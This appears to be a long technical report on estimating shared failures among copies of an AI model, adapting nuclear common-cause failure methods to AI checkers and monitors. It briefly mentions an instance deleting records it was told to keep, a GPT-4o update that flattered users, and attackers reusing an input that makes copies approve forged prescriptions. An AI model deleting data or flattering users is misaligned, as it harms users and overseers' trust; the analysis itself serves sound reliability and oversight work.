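The inputs should be a random sample of the system's real work, because each average is over the inputs the system will receive. They should also be distinct. Zhang and Martinez used at most one solution per question because two solutions to the same question wouldn't have been independent. The mix of easy and difficult inputs affects Q_t most. If the pharmacy added 9,000 prescriptions that no instance ever got wrong, Q_t would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but the chance of a second failure would stay at 0.73. That conditional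 probability therefore applies more readily to a workload with a different number of easy cases.

Sampling settings should match those of the deployed system. Testers often turn off randomness to make results repeatable, but this forces θ to 0 or 1 and makes failures look fully shared. The prompts should match too. Yu and colleagues gave each of eight runs a differently structured prompt, with one asking for algebra and another for an estimate, for example. The correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by 16 per cent on average. In one of the exceptions it rose by 90 per cent, because a weak model that had been guessing between two options began to favour the same one. Varied prompts are worth trying, but the operator has to check that they reduce the correlation.

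Two runs per input are enough to estimate ρ if the correct answers are known. Estimating how often all k copies fail takes at least k runs per input, unless the operator assumes a shape for the distribution of θ. If f of n runs fail on an input, the estimate of θ^k is C(f, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs in which every run failed. For 7 failures in 10 runs, the estimate of θ⁴ is 35/210, or 0.17. Raising the observed failure rate of 0.7 to the fourth power gives 0.24, but this method overestimates θ⁴ on average because it treats the observed rate as exact. Averaging the C(f, k) / C(n, k) estimates over all inputs gives an estimate of E[θ^k].

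Beyond that minimum, new inputs are a better use of the budget than more runs. With four runs on each of 1,000 prescriptions, the pharmacy's estimate that all four instances fail 5.5 per cent of the time has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Unlimited runs on the same prescriptions would reduce the margin only to 1.2 points. Bay and Yearick's 95 per cent interval for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K is 0.24 to 0.54, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

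The analyst can calculate such intervals by resampling the inputs. A computer draws 1,000 prescriptions at random from the pharmacy's 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each prescription's four results together, and recalculates every parameter. After several thousand repetitions, the interval for each parameter is the middle 95 per cent of its values. Resampling the 4,000 answers one at a time would treat them as independent and make the interval for Q_t too narrow, at about 9.1 to 10.9 per cent instead of 8.4 to 11.6 per cent.

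### When nobody knows the correct answers

Finding the correct answers can cost far more than running the model. An operator could avoid that cost by assuming that the copies are right whenever they agree, but would then miss every mistake the copies share. The same flaw affects proposals from supporters of N-version programming, described by Knight and Leveson, to test two programs on large numbers of inputs and accept any output on which the programs agreed.

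Zhang and Martinez examined a more careful version of this idea. They fitted statistical models to the ratings alone and compared the estimated error rates with human labels. One statistical model assumed independent errors, which made agreement count as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate (the rate at which an AI model accepts wrong solutions plus the rate at which it rejects right ones) in all 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and test set, typically by 31 percentage points.

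A beta-binomial version did better because it allowed for correlated errors. Zhang and Martinez proved that, without known answers, this version generally needs at least five ratings per item. When ρ is 1, no number of ratings is enough, because all the ratings of an item are identical and can't show whether the model correctly accepted a good solution or wrongly accepted a bad one. The method is also unreliable when ρ is close to 1. In simulations with a ρ of 0.9, ten ratings per item and a true total error rate of 25 per cent, the average estimate was about 6 per cent.

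So the method is weakest when failures are mostly shared, which is when an operator most needs to know the error rate. Checking some answers independently removes this problem. If all the copies agree on a prescription, the operator can compare their answer with the correct one, established by a pharmacist, to see whether they were all right or all wrong.

### Rare misbehaviour

The correlations measured so far come from mathematics, question answering and judging solutions, where failure usually means that the model wasn't good enough. An operator may be more worried about rare misbehaviour, such as an instance deleting records it was told to keep. Zhang and Martinez don't claim that their correlations apply to other tasks, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to apply to misbehaviour.

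Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000. It could misbehave every time in one scenario out of 1,000, a tenth of the time in one scenario out of 100, or one time in 1,000 in every scenario. If one copy misbehaves, the probability that a second copy in the same scenario also misbehaves is 1, 0.1 or 0.001, respectively.

If ten instances are run in each of 1,000 scenarios, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the scenarios will trigger the first pattern. A better plan is to run 30,000 scenarios once each, which should produce about 30 cases of misbehaviour, and then run ten fresh instances in each of those 30 scenarios. A scenario reaches the second stage with probability θ, so the share of the 300 new runs that misbehave estimates E[θ²]/E[θ]. The three patterns would produce about 300, 30 and 0.3 cases of misbehaviour in the new runs. This count must exclude the original 30 runs,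 because they were selected for having misbehaved.

The plan resembles staggered testing, but it needs no correction for the test schedule because it estimates a conditional probability directly. It also uses only 1 per cent more resources than the first stage alone.

Published evaluations can serve the same purpose if they give the numbers of runs and failures for each scenario. An overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 fits all three patterns, so it can't show whether a second copy would help.

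## Estimating the parameters for copies doing different work

The city council's 200 instances do unrelated work, so the council would learn little from giving many of them the same input. It needs to know whether letters, building permits and repair schedules could all go wrong on the same day. That would probably require a change that affects many instances at once, such as a new version of the model or a fault in the service that runs it. The council can't test for faults it hasn't thought of, so it has to learn from incidents, as nuclear analysts do.

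### From plant reports to failure counts

Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, published the first estimates from the NRC's common-cause database. They searched reports from 1980 to 1995, some about events at whole plants and others about single pieces of equipment. An event counted as a common-cause failure if it met four conditions:

- Two or more components failed, or had a defect that would have made them fail if called on.
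- The failures came close enough together to put the safety system's task in doubt.
- A single cause and a coupling factor linked them.
- The trouble arose inside the components' own boundaries.

Analysts then gave each event a code for its cause and another for its coupling factor. Two analysts reviewed every event, a risk analyst checked the results, and an expert from outside the laboratory reviewed them. Marshall and colleagues still list the analysts' interpretation as a source of uncertainty, because the original reports often contain too little information.

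The inconsistent cause codes that Wishart and colleagues found can lead to different remedies. One common-cause record lists the cause as staff not following the correct procedure, which retraining would address, but the records of its two individual failures list the cause as a fault in the procedure itself.

The estimates also depend on which events are left out. Of the 164 common-cause events that Wishart and colleagues count from 2006 to 2020, 53 involve only setpoints (the values at which devices are meant to act) that had moved outside their permitted limits. They argue that these events don't belong in a failure database if the equipment would still have worked. The council would make the same mistake if it counted every letter that broke its style guide as a failed task.

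### Writing impact vectors

A report may be unclear about how many components failed or whether they failed for the same reason. The analyst can record that uncertainty in an impact vector, which lists the probability that the event disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives examples for a group of three components. If all three certainly failed from one cause, the vector is [0, 0, 1]. A less certain event has the vector [0.81, 0.18, 0.01], which an analyst would get if one component had failed and the other two were each damaged enough to have a one-in-ten chance of failing.

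The next table is an invented record from several plants, each with a group of four pumps.

| Event | One fails | Two fail | Three fail | Four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 unrelated failures of single pumps | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A faulty calibration procedure disables all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad lubricant stops two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Humidity stops one and damages two others | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 |
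| Two fail three weeks apart, perhaps from one cause | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61.81 | 1.68 | 0.01 | 1 |

The analyst thinks there is an even chance that the two pump failures in the last event had a shared cause. If they did, this was one event that disabled two pumps. If they didn't, it was two events that disabled one pump each. The average is 1 single failure and 0.5 of a double failure.

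Dividing each total by their sum, 64.5 events, gives the alpha factors. For example, α_4 is 1/64.5, or 0.0155. If each pump fails on 1 demand in 100, the formula for simultaneous tests gives a probability of about 0.0006 that one cause disables all four.

### Adjusting for the size of the group

An analyst can adapt this record to a plant with three pumps by imagining that one pump is removed at random from each group of four. An event that disabled two of the four has an even chance of becoming a single failure, because the removed pump may be one of the two that failed. An event that disabled all four becomes one that disables all three.

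To estimate how an event in a small group of pumps would have affected a larger group, analysts usually assume that each added pump would have failed with some fixed probability, which plays the same role as p in the shock model. According to Ma and Kvarfordt, analysts used 0.85 until the 2003 update, which replaced it with 0.5 because 0.85 was considered very conservative. An event that disabled both pumps in a pair would have disabled all the pumps in a group of four with probability 0.72 under the old value and 0.25 under the new one.

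This kind of extrapolation quickly becomes unreliable for an AI fleet. Suppose a bad update makes all four instances in a pilot group fail. If each added instance fails with a probability of 0.5, the same update would almost never make all 200 fail. But it might well do so if the flaw affects every task. The analyst has to decide from the cause whether the event was a lethal shock. Recording how many of the 200 instances failed is safer than extrapolating from a pilot group.

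### Combining new events with old ones

Sixty-odd events are too few to settle how often all four pumps fail together, so analysts combine them with wider experience through a Bayesian update. They start from a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about the alpha factors before seeing the new record. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. It works like a set of imaginary earlier events. Ma and Kvarfordt's prior for a group of four is equivalent to 90.7 single failures, 1.26 double failures, 0.402 triple failures and 0.231 failures of all four. The analyst adds the new counts n_k to these numbers, A_k, and divides by the new total:

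α_k = (A_k + n_k) / Σ(A_j + n_j), summed over j from 1 to m.

| Evidence | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 | α_4 | One cause disables all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.980 | 0.0136 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Invented record alone | 0.958 | 0.0260 | 0.0002 | 0.0155 | 0.0006 |
| Both | 0.971 | 0.0187 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0003 |

The calibration error, a single event, has a large influence. Without it, the combined α_4 would be 0.0015 instead of 0.0078.

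An AI operator shouldn't borrow this prior. It counts as much as about 93 observed failure events, nearly all of them failures of one component, so it would outweigh the evidence from a small fleet. Suppose an operator runs instances in groups of four and sees 20 failure events, every one of which affects the whole group. The updated estimate of α_4 would be only 0.18. It would take about 830 such events in a row to raise the estimate to 0.9.

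Troffaes and colleagues offer a more cautious method, which uses a set of priors and gives the lowest and highest expected value for each alpha factor. If the operator allowed every prior with the weight of two events, the same 20 failures would put the expected value of α_4 between 0.91 and 1. With no failures, the range would be 0 to 1, which correctly reflects that a new operator's own records give no information about α_4.

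### The nuclear industry's shrinking record

The nuclear industry has collected records of these events for decades, but it now has few new ones. Ma and colleagues give the American counts below. In a complete failure, every component in the group certainly failed from one shared cause, close together in time.

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
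| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the yearly rate still fell by a factor of ten. The exact totals are somewhat uncertain, since this table adds up to 405 events and Wishart and colleagues give 434 for the same years, but that difference is much smaller than the decline.

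As common-cause failures become rarer, analysts have less data to work from. Ma and colleagues call the decline one of the biggest problems for future estimates and think the industry may need a new method. Including more of the older data would overstate today's risk, because plants had many more common-cause failures in the past. The 2003 estimates therefore begin with events from 1985, the 2005 estimates with 1991 and the 2009 estimates with 1997. The 2020 estimates use only the most recent 15 years.

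Some categories of equipment now have almost no failure data. Only five American plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies backup water for removing heat from the reactor. From 2006 to 2020, these plants recorded no common-cause failures of the pumps and at most one failure of a single pump, so the published alpha factors for them come almost entirely from the prior.

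A counting rule can easily change a result, as it did for the same pumps. The original 2020 estimates included plants with only one such pump, where two can't fail together. Removing those plants cut the number of single failures for one failure mode from 10.8 to 1 and raised α_2 by 41 per cent, from 0.0139 to 0.0196, although no new failures had been found. An AI operator would make the same error if it counted failures from times when only one instance was running.

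Parameters also vary widely by type of equipment. Travelling screens, which keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, have an α_2 of 0.153 for clogging in extreme conditions, 14 times the value for motor-driven pumps failing to start. Ma and colleagues report that priors built only from strainer data are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent lower. The NRC plans to use separate priors for each type in its next update. Since values differ this much between types of equipment, those for pumps or strainers are unlikely to be a good guide to instances of an AI model.

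### Coding two AI incidents

Developers have published accounts of some AI incidents, and an analyst can try to write impact vectors for them. In two cases from 2025, changes reached many instances doing unrelated work.

Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs in its postmortem on the decline in Claude's answers that summer. One of them, starting on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a change on 29 August in how the servers shared the load. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

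The other is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

The table codes both incidents for a group of four instances chosen at random. Its values for the routing bug are based on the assumption that each instance had the same chance of being hit, independently of the others. Each row leaves out the probability that the incident reached none of the four.

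| Incident | Reaches one | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing bug, first weeks (0.8% of requests) | 0.031 | 0.0004 | 0.000002 | 0.000000004 |
| Routing bug, worst hour (16% of requests) | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |
| Routing bug, whole period (30% of users) | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o update, after the full rollout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three rows for the routing bug describe one incident, but the probability that it reached all four instances varies by a factor of two million. Part of the variation comes from the bug getting worse. The rest comes from the time window, because an instance that sends more messages is more likely to have one routed to the wrong server. The last row roughly approximates an instance by treating each user as one. An analyst has to decide how long the council's window is before writing an impact vector for this bug.

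The assumption of independence is doubtful as well. Anthropic explained that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. One customer's instances may also have tended to use the same servers. If they always did, the bug would have hit all of them or none, and the probability that it reached all four in the worst hour would be 0.16 instead of 0.0007. Where the true probability lies between these values can't be determined from the published figures.

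Each row shows which instances the incident reached, not which ones failed. Anthropic did not report how many misrouted requests ended in a wrong answer. If all of them did, about 32 of the council's tasks would have failed in the worst hour, assuming one task for each of its 200 instances. That is more than the ten serious errors a day that the staff can correct. If only a tenth did, about three tasks would have failed, and the staff could have corrected them.

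The GPT-4o update raises the same difficulty more sharply. Every instance running the new version had the flaw, but a user who asked for a recipe probably got a good one. If failure means running a version that OpenAI had to withdraw, the vector is [0, 0, 0, 1]. If it means giving harmful advice, an analyst would need to know how often the update did so, and OpenAI didn't publish that number. If it did so in 5 per cent of conversations, all four instances would fail together with a probability of only about 6 in a million.

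The routing bug also fails one of the screening conditions because it arose in the hosting, so it belongs in the fault tree as a separate event. The impact vector is still useful, because the tree must include the probability that each instance fails once the fault has occurred. A customer such as the council may be unable to tell a hosting fault from a flaw in the weights, so it could instead draw the boundary around the whole service and leave hosting faults out of the tree.

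### Rollouts and serving faults as shocks

Both incidents resemble shocks in the binomial failure rate model. The shock is a rollout or serving fault, and the conditional failure probability p is the share of instances it reaches multiplied by the chance that a reached instance fails.

An AI operator can log every change it makes to its prompts, tools or model version. This log includes the harmless shocks, which nuclear plant operators can't count. With enough logged changes, the AI operator can estimate both how often shocks occur and how many of them do damage.

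Suppose each of the council's instances finishes one task a day, and each task has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error on an ordinary day. In a year of 250 working days, the council logs 40 changes. Thirty-six do no harm, three each spoil 2 per cent of that day's tasks, and one spoils 30 per cent. The staff can't cope with more than ten errors a day.

| Kind of day | Days a year | Chance of more than ten errors | Expected overloaded days a year |
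|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or with a harmless change | 246 | 0.0007% | 0.002 |
| Change that spoils 2% of tasks | 3 | 4% | 0.12 |
| Change that spoils 30% of tasks | 1 | Nearly 100% | 1 |

The staff should therefore expect to be overwhelmed about once a year. If the council knew only its average error rate and treated the errors as independent, it would expect this about once in 170 years.

A single value of p would also mislead the council. The four harmful changes spoil 9 per cent of tasks on average, and a shock of that size nearly always produces more than ten errors, so an analyst who used the average would predict about four overloaded days a year. The analyst has to keep the large change separate from the small ones, even though its rate is very uncertain. One event in one year is compatible with a true rate anywhere from once in 40 years to more than five times a year.

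### Gaps in the public record

Published incidents are a poor substitute for such a log. To estimate how often shocks occur, an analyst needs to know how many rollouts went well, which developers seldom announce. To estimate Q_t, the analyst also needs the total number of tasks that instances attempted. Anthropic's percentages are unusually helpful because they have a denominator, but they don't show how many instances any one customer was running at the time.

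Companies are also more likely to write about large incidents than small ones. For example, if the plant had reported only a tenth of the 3,600 single failures among the four pumps used to compare the failure models, α_4 would have risen from 0.011 to 0.078. With the correct Q_t, the estimated chance that one cause disables all four pumps would have been about five times too high.

The nuclear database has a milder version of this bias. Wishart and colleagues note that only two common-cause events have an unknown cause, compared with about 438 single failures. They suggest that analysts may spend more time on events that affect several components. Similarly, an AI developer is more likely to investigate an outage than one bad letter.

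Undetected failures can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Staff may notice when one permit instance disagrees with the others but miss a mistake that all of them share. The record then omits a larger proportion of shared failures than of single ones, which makes the instances look more independent than they are. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o release did not measure excessive flattery, and its trial with a small group of users looked favourable, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

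Models also change too quickly to build up a long record. If a model runs for six months without a shared failure, the council can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happen less than about six times a year. Nuclear analysts consider even 15 years of data sparse for some types of pump.

The council could combine records from several models, but some parts of those records carry over better than others. A flaw in the weights may disappear when the developer retrains the model. But the council may test and release new prompts the same way for years, so an old record of how often prompt changes go wrong could still be useful.

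### What a usable log would contain

An operator that wants to estimate these parameters has to start recording before anything goes wrong.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every change to the weights, prompts, tools and servers, including harmless ones | Counting shocks |
| The version, prompt, tools and server behind each task | Finding which instances a change reached |
| Tasks attempted, including successes | Estimating Q_t |
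| How many instances were running, reached, checked and found to have failed | Writing impact vectors |
| When each failure happened and when staff found it | Applying a time window |
| Whether staff found it by random check, complaint or chance | Correcting for failures that nobody noticed |
| The original description, with any doubts about the cause | Letting a later analyst code the event again |

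Customers of a hosted model can fill in most of the table themselves, but they may not know which server handled a task or when the developer changed something. They would have to ask the developer to include that information with each answer.

Random checks cost the most, but they can catch mistakes that every instance shares. If the council's staff check 20 randomly chosen tasks a day, they are almost certain to see at least one failure from a change that spoils 30 per cent of tasks, but have only a one-in-three chance if the change spoils 2 per cent. Smaller shocks will therefore often go unnoticed unless they last several days.

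The log should also allow more than one cause per failure, with a weight for each, as Wishart and colleagues propose for the nuclear database. If an instance misread an ambiguous instruction, the failure could count half towards the prompt and half towards the model's weights.

A single operator probably won't see many large shared failures, so operators would learn more by combining their logs. Nuclear analysts have done this with sensitive data. Marshall and colleagues used proprietary event records, but anyone could use the estimates they drew from them. According to the ICDE Project's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common Cause Failure Events*, several countries began exchanging common-cause data in 1994. AI companies could likewise publish impact vectors and task counts without revealing what their customers typed.

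## Choosing values when there are no failure records

Operators sometimes have to assess a system before it has run, when they have no logs and little time for tests. Safety engineers have many methods for this. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) found 20 versions of the beta-factor model. Nine estimate β from failure records, nine use an expert's assessment of the system's defences, and two combine both approaches. The best-known expert method is the checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508.

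### The IEC 61508 checklist

The checklist has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence. An engineer answers them, adds up the scores and converts the total into a value of β, which is lower when the defences are better.

Some questions concern separation, such as whether the signal cables of redundant channels follow separate routes. Others concern diversity, such as whether one channel is electronic and the other uses a relay, or whether different people maintain the two channels at different times.

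Each question's scores also depend on whether the equipment has a diagnostic test, which automatically detects dangerous failures, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024). The engineer gets two fractions, β for dangerous failures that the test would miss and β_D for those it would detect. Testing helps because shared causes often disable hardware gradually. If humidity has ruined one gas detector, a test may reveal the failure before the next detector fails. There would be no such warning with the pharmacy's three instances, because they misread the same prescription at the same time.

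The checklist gives values of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a range of about 0.5 to 5 per cent for diverse programmable electronics. These ranges are far too low for copies of one model. In the published tests of copies given the same input, when one copy failed, a second also failed 45 to 86 per cent of the time. The checklist would give three copies in three distant data centres good marks for separation, and even the worst marks on every question would give a β of no more than 10 per cent.

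IEC (2010) describes the checklist as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures" and doesn't claim that it covers such cases. A flaw in a model's weights is closer to what engineers call a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in design or specification and recurs whenever the same conditions do. A draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Developers must follow prescribed working methods, including an independent assessment, and may then treat the safety target as met. The draft adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex chips, but its common-cause method still covers only hardware.

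SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2010) sets out a Norwegian method that does include software and human failures in its calculations.

The checklist has weaknesses even for hardware. Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that nobody has explained the basis for the scores, which makes it hard to add questions about new technology. A later thesis, *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026), compares the checklist with railway safety records. Most common-cause failures on the railways came from how people operated the equipment, whereas the checklist emphasises design. The thesis finds that the checklist often overestimates β. For copies of an AI model, the checklist would underestimate β.

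### Scoring software in several groups

Shorthill and colleagues adapted an older checklist, related to this one, to software in nuclear plants. It has eight items, each graded from A (poor defences) to E (ideal defences). Each grade is worth a set number of points, and β is the total divided by a fixed number. The hardware version can't give a β above 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues raised the limit to 0.999 for software and gave about half of the available points to two items, the similarity of the programs and the similarity of their inputs.

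The table gives scores for four instances with the same weights, run either with one shared prompt or with a separate prompt and host for each instance. Each prompt counts as a separate source of input. The grades for the other six items, such as testing and safety culture, come from Shorthill and colleagues' example of a reactor shutdown system.

| Item | Same prompt | Four different prompts |
|---|---|---|
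| Similarity of the programs | 23,976 | 23,976 |
| Similarity of the inputs | 23,976 | 135 |
| Other six items | 8,830 | 8,830 |
| Total | 56,782 | 32,941 |
| β (total divided by 100,000) | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Using separate hosts makes no difference to the score, because the software version doesn't count physical separation.

Neither value of β is convincing. Copies of an ordinary program with identical inputs should share nearly all their failures, yet β is only 0.57. It could approach 1 only if the developers also had bad grades for testing, training and safety culture, which affect how many defects a program has but do little to stop a defect from reaching every copy. The benefit of separate prompts also looks too large. They reduce β by 42 per cent here, whereas Yu and colleagues found that varied prompts reduced the correlation between runs by only 16 per cent on average.

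The method becomes more useful when an instance shares different things with different other instances, because it can then belong to several groups, each with its own score. Suppose instances A and B have one prompt and C and D have another, while A and C run on one host and B and D on another. Instance A then belongs to the group of all four instances, the same-prompt pair A and B, and the same-host pair A and C.

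| Group | β from the scores | β after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| All four instances | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Pair with the same prompt | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Pair with the same host | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The scores add up to more than 1, which would mean that A has more shared failures than total failures. Kančev and Čepin, who devised the grouping method, suggest scaling the values down in proportion until they add up to 1. But with scaling, listing one more thing that the instances share can, oddly, make the loss of all four look less likely. Without the host pairs, the total would be just below 1 and the group of four would keep its β of 0.43. Including those pairs cuts that β by a quarter, to 0.32.

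An operator can keep the groups without using the scores by imagining 100 failures of instance A and estimating how many would affect all four instances, how many only A and B, how many only A and C, and how many A alone. These numbers would still be guesses, but they would add up to 100 from the start, and a colleague could challenge each one separately.

Changing the formula can matter as much as changing the scores. Shorthill and colleagues describe another checklist that multiplies 19 scores between 0 and 1 instead of adding them. If 18 almost worthless defences score 0.99 each and one good defence scores 0.1, β is 0.083. With this formula, a good safety culture could nearly cancel the effect of identical weights.

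### Ghanem and Al-Bander's shared-component model

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model directly to AI systems that check one another. A failure here means missing a fault, such as a duplicate invoice. The model starts from a list of what the checkers share, which can include the weights, training data, tools, safety filters and host. Each shared component i makes all the checkers miss a fault with probability c_i, independently of the other components. The probability that at least one of them does so is

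c = 1 − (1 − c_1)(1 − c_2)(1 − c_3)…

If shared weights cause a joint miss on 5 per cent of faults, shared tools on 2 per cent and a shared host on 1 per cent, c is 7.8 per cent. Giving one checker different tools and a different host would reduce c to 5 per cent.

When no shared component causes a miss, each checker misses the fault separately with probability q. Hence

Q_t = c + (1 − c)q

β = c / Q_t

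P(all k checkers miss) = c + (1 − c)q^k.

The lowest possible value of βQ_t is now c, which the analyst builds from a list of components and can lower by changing some of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the separate c_i, so they assign one value of β to each of four degrees of separation and assume that a checker misses 10 per cent of faults.

| What the two checkers share | β | Basis for the value | Floor on joint misses | Chance that the second catches what the first missed |
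|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompts, tools, filters and host | 0.90 | Assumed | 9.0% | 10% |
| Tools, filters or host, but not the model version | 0.70 | Assumed | 7.0% | 29% |
| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | A panel of AI judges | 4.6% | 51% |
| No learned component | 0.05 | Top of the IEC hardware range | 0.5% | 86% |

The value of 0.46 comes from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The calculation has three steps. The formula for effective sample size first gives the correlation between judges:

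9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2, so ρ = 0.4375.

In the shared-component model, the correlation and the miss rate determine c:

c / (1 − c) = ρQ_t / (1 − Q_t) = 0.4375 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.0486, so c = 0.0464.

Dividing by the miss rate gives β = 0.0464 / 0.1 = 0.46. The assumed miss rate has little effect on β, which would be 0.44 at a miss rate of 2 per cent and 0.53 at 30 per cent.

The other three values have less evidence to support them. No measurement supports 0.90 or 0.70, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call declared rather than estimated. The value of 0.05 is for a combination of an ordinary program and models from several developers. The program can check some things conclusively, such as whether an invoice matches an order. For faults it can't check, the low β depends on the models having little in common, but the results from the panel of judges suggest they have more in common than that. Ghanem and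 Al-Bander's alternative calculation uses 0.46 for those faults too.

It is also unclear how large the gap between copies and different models should be. The judges' correlation of 0.44 is within the range of 0.41 to 0.61 that Bay and Yearick found for copies of one model. The tasks were different, so this overlap doesn't rule out a benefit from using different models. These four values therefore combine measurements and guesses that nobody has compared on the same task.

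For copies of one model, the results depend heavily on the assumed β. Ghanem and Al-Bander also try β values from 0.80 to 0.95. As β rises over that range, the chance that a second copy catches what the first missed falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

The floors are also uncertain because results for pairs don't determine how larger groups fail. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare their shared-component model with the beta-binomial model from the pharmacy example. Both give a 4.9 per cent chance that two checkers miss the same fault. With nine checkers, the shared-component model gives 4.6 per cent and the beta-binomial, which has no floor, gives 0.9 per cent. So 4.6 per cent is the highest floor that the panel's results allow, and the true one could be zero. The models' predictions first differ at three checkers, so an operator has to test groups of at least three to tell them apart.

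Even with these doubts, the failure model can help in choosing between adding more copies and adding a different AI model. A pair of checkers from different developers would jointly miss 4.9 per cent of faults, whereas any number of copies would miss at least 9 per cent. If the true β for copies were 0.49 or less, enough copies could match the mixed pair.

### Priors for an operator that knows almost nothing

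An operator using the alpha-factor model needs a prior distribution before its first failure, and when there is little evidence, the choice of prior largely determines the estimate. Troffaes and colleagues give an example in which a group of four components had 36 failure events. Of these, 35 disabled one component, one disabled two and none disabled more. A prior based on an analyst's expectations gives a value of 0.001 for α_4, the probability that a failure event disables all four components. A uniform prior, which starts by treating all four sizes of event as equally likely, gives 0.025.

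Using a whole set of priors, known as an imprecise Dirichlet prior, avoids having to choose. If the set includes every possible starting value for α_k, the expected value after N events, of which n_k disabled exactly k components, lies between

n_k / (N + s) and (n_k + s) / (N + s).

The number s is the weight of the prior, measured in events. Troffaes and colleagues suggest choosing it by imagining future evidence. Suppose the operator starts with an upper limit of 1 on the probability that a failure affects all four instances. Then s is the number of single-instance failures the operator would need to see before halving that limit to 0.5. For nuclear-style data, they find values from 1 to 10 reasonable. They recommend using the whole range when some kinds of event have never occurred, because a low s reduces the estimates for those events too quickly.

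The next table follows an invented operator that runs its instances in groups of four. Four out of every five failure events affect the whole group. The last column uses Ma and Kvarfordt's nuclear prior, which has the weight of about 93 events, nearly all of them single failures.

| Events so far | Events affecting all four | Range for α_4, s = 2 | Range for α_4, s = 10 | α_4 with the nuclear prior |
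|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.27–0.93 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.80–0.80 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.68 |

After five events, the imprecise prior still allows a wide range of values, while the nuclear prior gives a single estimate that is about 20 times too low. The nuclear prior's estimate is still too low after 500 events, which is more than most operators will ever record.

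The ranges describe only the expected value of α_4, so they understate the uncertainty. After five events with s = 2, the 95 per cent intervals from the different priors together span 0.22 to almost 1.

An operator with relevant knowledge can narrow a wide range. In another of Troffaes and colleagues' examples, two power lines supply the same customers. Over 12 years, the lines had 11 failure events, three of which cut both lines. National statistics limited the plausible starting values, and the analysis put the rate of double failures between 0.19 and 0.24 a year. AI operators have no such statistics for systems like their own. If a similar operator published its counts, a newcomer could use them to set the limits, giving them little enough weight that its own failure data would soon outweigh them.

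### Whether copies deserve any credit

Since the values are so uncertain, one could refuse to assign any and treat all the copies as a single component, which amounts to setting β to 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander set β slightly lower, at 0.90, for two agents with the same underlying components, which leaves the second agent a 10 per cent chance of catching a fault the first missed. They describe agreement between such agents as "one opinion, not two", and give this check the lowest of their four grades for separation.

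The main argument for giving no credit is that, without failure records, nobody can check an assigned β. A developer that needs a β below 0.5 to meet its target can find reasons to choose 0.4. Giving no credit removes that temptation and forces the developer to find protection elsewhere, for example from a pharmacist, an ordinary program or a different model.

Any β is an average over some set of inputs, and attackers don't choose inputs at random. Someone who finds a sentence that makes one copy approve a forged prescription will probably try it on the others. For such inputs, the failure propensity θ may be close to 1, even if copies rarely fail together in normal work.

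Supporters of a bounded β can reply that a decision often doesn't require an exact value. Suppose the pharmacy runs two copies and stops a prescription if either answers "unsafe". Each copy passes 1 dangerous prescription in 100. The pharmacy doesn't know β but judges that it is between 0.5 and 0.95. Under the beta-factor model, both copies would then pass between 1 in 199 and 1 in 105 dangerous prescriptions.

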